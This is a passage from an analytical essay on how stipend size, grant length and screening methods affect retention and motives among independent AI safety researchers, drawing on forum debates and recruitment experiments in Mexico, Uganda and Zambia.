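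At present, the competition seems more likely to come from employers who pay better than grants do. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) described turning down highly paid jobs with no clear benefit to the world to start a charity, and feeling constant pressure from the community to choose otherwise. When a reader brought up pay, abrahamrowe favoured enough for people to have a family and save for retirement, but admitted that this standard stops working when an employer has to compete with the market. This problem is especially serious for AI safety groups because they compete directly with labs.

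### Keeping researchers

A researcher's decision to stay depends on how long the funding lasts as well as how much it pays each year. Someone with $100,000 a year for two years can sign a lease or plan for a child more safely than someone with $130,000 for one year.

The LTFF had to defend the length of its grants during its 2023 cash shortage. Caleb Parikh guessed that $100 right away was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later. A potential donor then asked in the comments on the EA Funds appeal why the LTFF didn't pay half of each stipend immediately and the rest when more money came in. The donor would rather fund 14 researchers this way than pay 10 similar researchers in full upfront.

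The LTFF replied that living on a 12-month grant was "already quite rough", and that three-month grants would lose some people to universities or companies. It said many of those who stayed would spend much of their time looking for jobs, project leads would struggle to hire, and funding a graduate student for part of a semester might be impossible. The fund also couldn't plan around money that a donor had not promised, and one of its managers doubted that waiting did as much harm as Parikh had guessed.

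On the donor's numbers, 14 researchers on short grants would produce more than 10 on long ones unless each lost over 29% of their output, or nearly a day and a half of a five-day week. That is a lot of time to spend job-hunting, but not absurd for someone whose income may stop in three months. The fund could lose far more if the best researchers left first. The LTFF based its prediction on experience and gave no figures for how many people would leave, but the prediction fits what researchers in other fields report. One scientist told Wellcome, a foundation that funds health research, that insecurity between fellowships can take a lot of time away from research.

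Even a year may be too short for people in mid-career. According to *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, which grew out of interviews with senior people in AI assurance, candidates with families and mortgages need at least two years of funding as well as reasonable pay. It suggests about 50% as the largest reasonable pay cut for someone moving to mission-driven work. Someone on $300,000 might therefore accept $150,000 a year for two years but refuse the same pay for one. The argument is about jobs at organisations, which are usually more secure than a solo grant.

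Longer grants don't cost more per year of research, but they make it harder for a funder to stop paying for work that goes badly. Suppose a fund gives ten people $100,000 a year for two years, and three of them do poor work in the first year. If the fund can't end their grants early, it spends $300,000 on their second year. If it reviews everyone after 12 months and gives those three people three months' notice, it spends only $75,000. The mid-career proposal also allows for reviews after 6 and 12 months. A fund that is short of cash may still struggle to set aside two years' money, but for other funds a two-year grant with reviews is a fairly cheap way to attract researchers.

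It is much less clear how many independent researchers leave because of money. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 72 people responded, or 46% of those cohorts. Of the respondents, 29% were doing independent alignment research and 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned). Only one worked on making AI more capable. These figures don't show whether a bigger stipend would have changed anyone's plans. Someone who leaves a grant for a lab's safety team also remains in the field, so a funder has to decide whether that counts as a loss.

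Very high pay doesn't guarantee that researchers will stay. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* describes elite researchers who kept moving between labs in 2026 even though the labs had offered them almost everything money could buy. But these researchers were choosing between enormous salaries, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a grantee would choose between $100,000 and a lab job that pays several times as much.

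Nobody appears to have measured how the size of a stipend affects how long independent researchers stay in safety research. The LTFF's managers cut some requests and paid others in full, so its records might provide a partial answer if someone checked which grantees were still doing safety research a few years later. The comparison could mislead, though, because people who asked for more probably had better offers elsewhere and might have been more likely to leave regardless of what the fund paid them.

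## Does lower pay keep out people who come for the money?

Funders who pay below industry rates do so partly to keep out people who want the money more than the work. Some of these people are opportunists who pretend to care about AI safety to get a grant and then do little with it. Others are sincere but less committed, and do the research but may choose topics they enjoy over ones that matter more. LTFF managers mostly had opportunists in mind. Parikh said the 70% rule was partly meant to discourage them, and a guest fund manager wrote that the discount was there "basically to prevent grift".

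The worry that grants attract people who come for the money spread during the funding boom of 2022. That April, CitizenTen warned in an EA Forum post, "The Vultures Are Circling", that people were boasting online about easy grants. One boast was "all I had to do was pretend to care about x". CitizenTen had also heard of chat servers devoted to gaming grant applications. The post's evidence was hearsay, and much of it concerned scholarships and community-building grants rather than research stipends. Nobody seems to have counted how many grantees were opportunists.

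In December 2025 another forum user, jenn, quoted the warning at length in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*. Anthropic's staff seemed likely to start donating on a large scale, and jenn worried about what kinds of people the money would attract and who might leave because of it. One commenter worried less about "some university student scamming a free trip" than about charities becoming afraid to criticise the AI companies their donors worked for, a problem that lower stipends would not solve.

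### What accepting less pay reveals

An activist who had worked for climate and animal-rights groups for two and a half years, at about £800 a month, argued for moderate pay on the EA Forum. People who care mainly about helping others will accept a moderate salary, the activist wrote, but a higher one will also attract people who care less, making the average applicant less altruistic. Interviewers could try to reject them, but the activist doubted that anyone can reliably tell a 7 out of 10 altruist from an 8. Once hired, less committed people might choose research questions because they are interesting, and recruit others like themselves. The activist had seen two such colleagues seriously disrupt the work of ten others.

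Solo grantees have no colleagues to recruit or disrupt, but the concern about choosing interesting questions over important ones applies even more strongly to them, because they have no manager to object.

The argument is that accepting low pay is a costly signal, a sacrifice that shows a person's motives because someone without those motives would not make it. Someone who turns down a $150,000 salary for a $105,000 stipend must value other things about the work at $45,000 a year or more. That shows they want something besides money, but it may be the freedom of having no boss rather than safer AI.

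A fund can deter people who care only about money with a discount smaller than 30%. As one forum commenter pointed out, such a person should turn down $99,000 if they could earn $100,000 elsewhere. The discount probably has to be somewhat larger than that, because a grant is more flexible than most jobs. A 30% cut makes more sense as a test of how much applicants care.

Either way, the test works only if the applicant really gives up the pay. For example, three people who could each earn $150,000 in industry, judging by their CVs, would each get a stipend of $105,000 under the 70% rule.

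| Applicant | Yearly pay without the grant | Yearly pay with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could really earn $150,000 | $150,000 | $105,000 | −$45,000 |
| Could really earn only $60,000 | $60,000 | $105,000 | +$45,000 |
| Secretly keeps a $150,000 job and does almost no research | $150,000 | $255,000 | +$105,000 |

The discount deters only the person with a real $150,000 alternative, who is probably the one the fund most wants. For someone who could earn only $60,000, the grant is a 75% raise. If a manager estimated that person's prospects correctly, the rule would set the offer at $42,000, though the guest manager might have paid $60,000 or more. Paying that much is generous to honest newcomers, but it removes the deterrent for anyone with poor alternatives. Someone who secretly keeps a job would come out far ahead even on half the stipend, so only checking their work would stop them.

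What an applicant could earn elsewhere may therefore be better evidence of motive than the size of the stipend. One donor to AI safety was less worried about being misled by charity staff who could clearly earn more elsewhere, but gave this factor only about 2% of the weight in deciding where to donate.

### Committed people who need the money

Low pay also turns away committed people. A reader of the activist's post knew EAs who, however committed, couldn't always afford a pay cut because they supported children, ageing parents, or a spouse who was disabled or whose visa didn't allow them to work. The activist agreed that such people should get more, but another reader pointed out that employers generally can't legally base pay on family circumstances. The LTFF didn't employ its grantees, though, and at least one of its managers took family circumstances into account.

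Willingness to accept lower pay also depends on savings. Giving up $45,000 a year is fairly easy for someone who has already made a million dollars at a technology company, and nearly impossible for someone with large debts. A fund that selects for this willingness is therefore partly selecting for wealth. One forum user, who had recently worked for much less money and been less happy and healthy as a result, objected to making people "test their purity" in this way.

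The activist worried mainly about salaries above $150,000 or 120% of the market rate, and was not defending very low pay. The LTFF's typical stipend of about $100,000 was well below $150,000. The activist also thought some loss of commitment might be worth accepting if advanced AI is likely to arrive soon, as many AI safety funders believe it is.

Willingness to accept less pay is also a poor guide to the other qualities a funder wants. Many charity workers accept modest salaries but don't share EA's concern for doing the most good per dollar. A critic of the activist's argument cited surveys of the general public, led by Lucius Caviola, that measured how willing people were to help others, including distant strangers, and to choose the most effective way of doing so. The correlation between the two was about 0.24. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average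 generosity also have an above-average focus on effectiveness, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

Another commenter thought a correlation of 0.24 was quite respectable for personality research, and doubted that it revealed much about the underlying traits. The researchers had chosen survey questions partly because the answers predicted interest in EA, which could have raised or lowered the correlation. A similar measure of generosity gave 0.39, which would raise the 58% to about 63%. Even then, a funder who wants good judgement would do better to test for it directly.

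The critic thought that people who fool themselves about the value of their projects were a bigger problem than people who lie to funders. Low pay is unlikely to solve that problem, since someone who sincerely believes in a useless idea may accept half their market salary to work on it. But lower pay may still give funders some information if applicants learn to say the right things in interviews, because giving up $45,000 a year is harder.

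Larsen's point about buying time also counts against using frugality as a test of commitment. Another forum writer gave the example of an employee who earns $50 an hour and does work worth $500 an hour to the world, but spends an hour on the phone to recover a fraudulent $100 charge. If the employer paid them $100 to work for that hour instead, the employee would be no worse off and the world would gain $400. As evidence of commitment, the writer preferred sacrifices that are useful in themselves, such as doing unpleasant but important tasks or admitting a painful mistake.

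### What happened when recruiters offered more

Economists have randomly varied job advertisements to test whether better rewards attract less altruistic people. The jobs were in public services and paid at most about $500 a month, so they were very different from research grants.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a drive by Mexico's government to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest areas. Recruiters offered 5,000 pesos a month at 65 randomly chosen sites and 3,750 at 41 others. Of the 2,254 applicants who took an exam, those at the higher-paying sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored half a point higher on a 12-point reasoning test. They also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about their motivation for public service.

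The higher wage was about 117% of the average applicant's last wage, and the lower wage about 88%. The experiment suggests that a recruiter can raise pay from somewhat below people's previous wage to somewhat above it without attracting people with worse motives. But only 14% of applicants had a job when they applied, so many may have had no alternative that paid as well as their last job.

The evidence on motives was also less clear than the questionnaire suggests. About 61% of applicants at the lower-paying sites had done charity work in the past year, compared with 51% at the higher-paying ones, but rates of volunteering were almost the same. Applicants described their own motives in an exam for a job they wanted, so opportunists had a reason to lie. Dal Bó and colleagues made applicants sign an honour code and saw no sign of distorted answers. They did not measure how well anyone did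 the job.

Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) reports a more worrying result from Uganda, where the charity BRAC was recruiting women as part-time health promoters to visit households, give health advice and sell products such as soap and pain relievers. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* explains that promoters' earnings varied widely, and that different villages got leaflets with different figures from this range. Some women read that they could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), others up to 30,000, and others at least 7,000.

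The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy instead of two, but women who had already volunteered in health became less likely to apply. About 47% of the women who saw it thought the job put earning money ahead of social goals, compared with 40% of those who saw the lowest figure. Women recruited with the highest figure also did fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers. After two years they were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. BRAC responded by presenting the job more as volunteering and playing down the money.

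*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that varied advertised career prospects rather than pay. The government was hiring community health workers in 48 districts. Posters in half of the districts advertised the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer, while those in the other half stressed service to the community. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied.

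Applicants who saw the career posters had better exam results than other applicants and, on average, seemed slightly less devoted to their communities, though that gap could easily be chance. The gap came from the weaker candidates, and the strongest were about equally devoted in both groups. Hiring panels mostly chose strong candidates. The health workers recruited with career posters made 29% more household visits than the other recruits, and about 16% of young children in their areas were underweight, compared with 21% elsewhere.

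Ashraf and colleagues explain this by looking at what applicants could do instead. Very able people usually have good alternatives, so those who apply for a modestly paid public job probably care about it a lot. Better rewards attract more of these people, but also weaker candidates who care less. This does little harm if the panel can recognise ability and turns the weaker candidates down. If it picked applicants at random, it would hire less devoted staff.

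This may partly explain the different result in Uganda. BRAC's recruiters had only two or three applicants per vacancy, while the Zambian panels interviewed nearly five. The Ugandan women also knew little about the job, so a high earnings figure could change their idea of its purpose. Some may have quit out of disappointment rather than because they had come for the wrong reasons. Ashraf and colleagues describe the 14-point gap as a reaction to an unpleasant surprise about earnings. Disappointment might also explain some of the difference in performance.

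AI safety funders can probably expect something like the Zambian result when they can judge an applicant's ability, as they can with established researchers. It is less likely with newcomers, who have little work to show. The result also depends on able people earning more elsewhere. If stipends matched lab salaries, a brilliant applicant could find a grant attractive without caring about safety. So the experiments support paying enough to attract able people, but not necessarily matching their best offer.

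The problem found in Uganda seems less likely to affect experienced applicants, who propose their own projects and know what the work is for. It could affect outsiders who first hear about AI safety through news of large stipends. These experiments also provide little evidence about people who take the money and do nothing. BRAC's supervisors visited each promoter every week, but an independent researcher can easily go six months without anyone checking on them.

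### Other ways to screen applicants

An applicant's past work is usually better evidence than the salary they would accept. A commenter on jenn's post suggested asking for "proof of novel work", such as an insightful write-up or a useful side project on the problem that nobody else had done. This requirement tests both ability and interest, and someone who only wants money may not bother. But it also favours people with savings and free evenings, because most newcomers have to do the work unpaid. A write-up is also weaker evidence now that AI models can draft a convincing one. A half-hour conversation about it would help, because someone who did the thinking should be able to explain what they tried and why it failed.

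References take little effort to check, and a former mentor may know things that an application doesn't show, such as whether the person finishes projects. They work badly for people outside the field's social circles, including many of the researchers in countries with lower living costs whom the LTFF hoped to reach. Some funders go further and support only people they already know or have found themselves, which excludes most strangers with good ideas as well as most with bad motives.

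The LTFF often gave newcomers about six months of funding to try alignment research, and renewed it if they did well. At $100,000 a year, this limits the loss on an opportunist to $50,000, instead of $100,000 for a full-year grant. But honest grantees also have to reapply. If one grantee in ten is an opportunist and the other nine each spend a month on the renewal, the fund loses $75,000 of research time to save $50,000. The trial is worthwhile only if renewal takes each honest grantee less than about three weeks. A short progress check halfway through a full-year grant would get most of the benefit and take less of grantees' time.

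Public reports make it harder to take a grant and disappear. Other researchers can spot empty work that a part-time fund manager might miss, and the next funder can look up what an applicant did with earlier money. A week spent writing a report costs about $2,000 of a $100,000 stipend. Some results, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, are too dangerous to publish, so the funder would need a private version of the report. Reports also favour people who write well about minor findings, and they give grantees a reason to hide failures. A funder can reduce that incentive by renewing grants for people who explain clearly why an idea didn't work.
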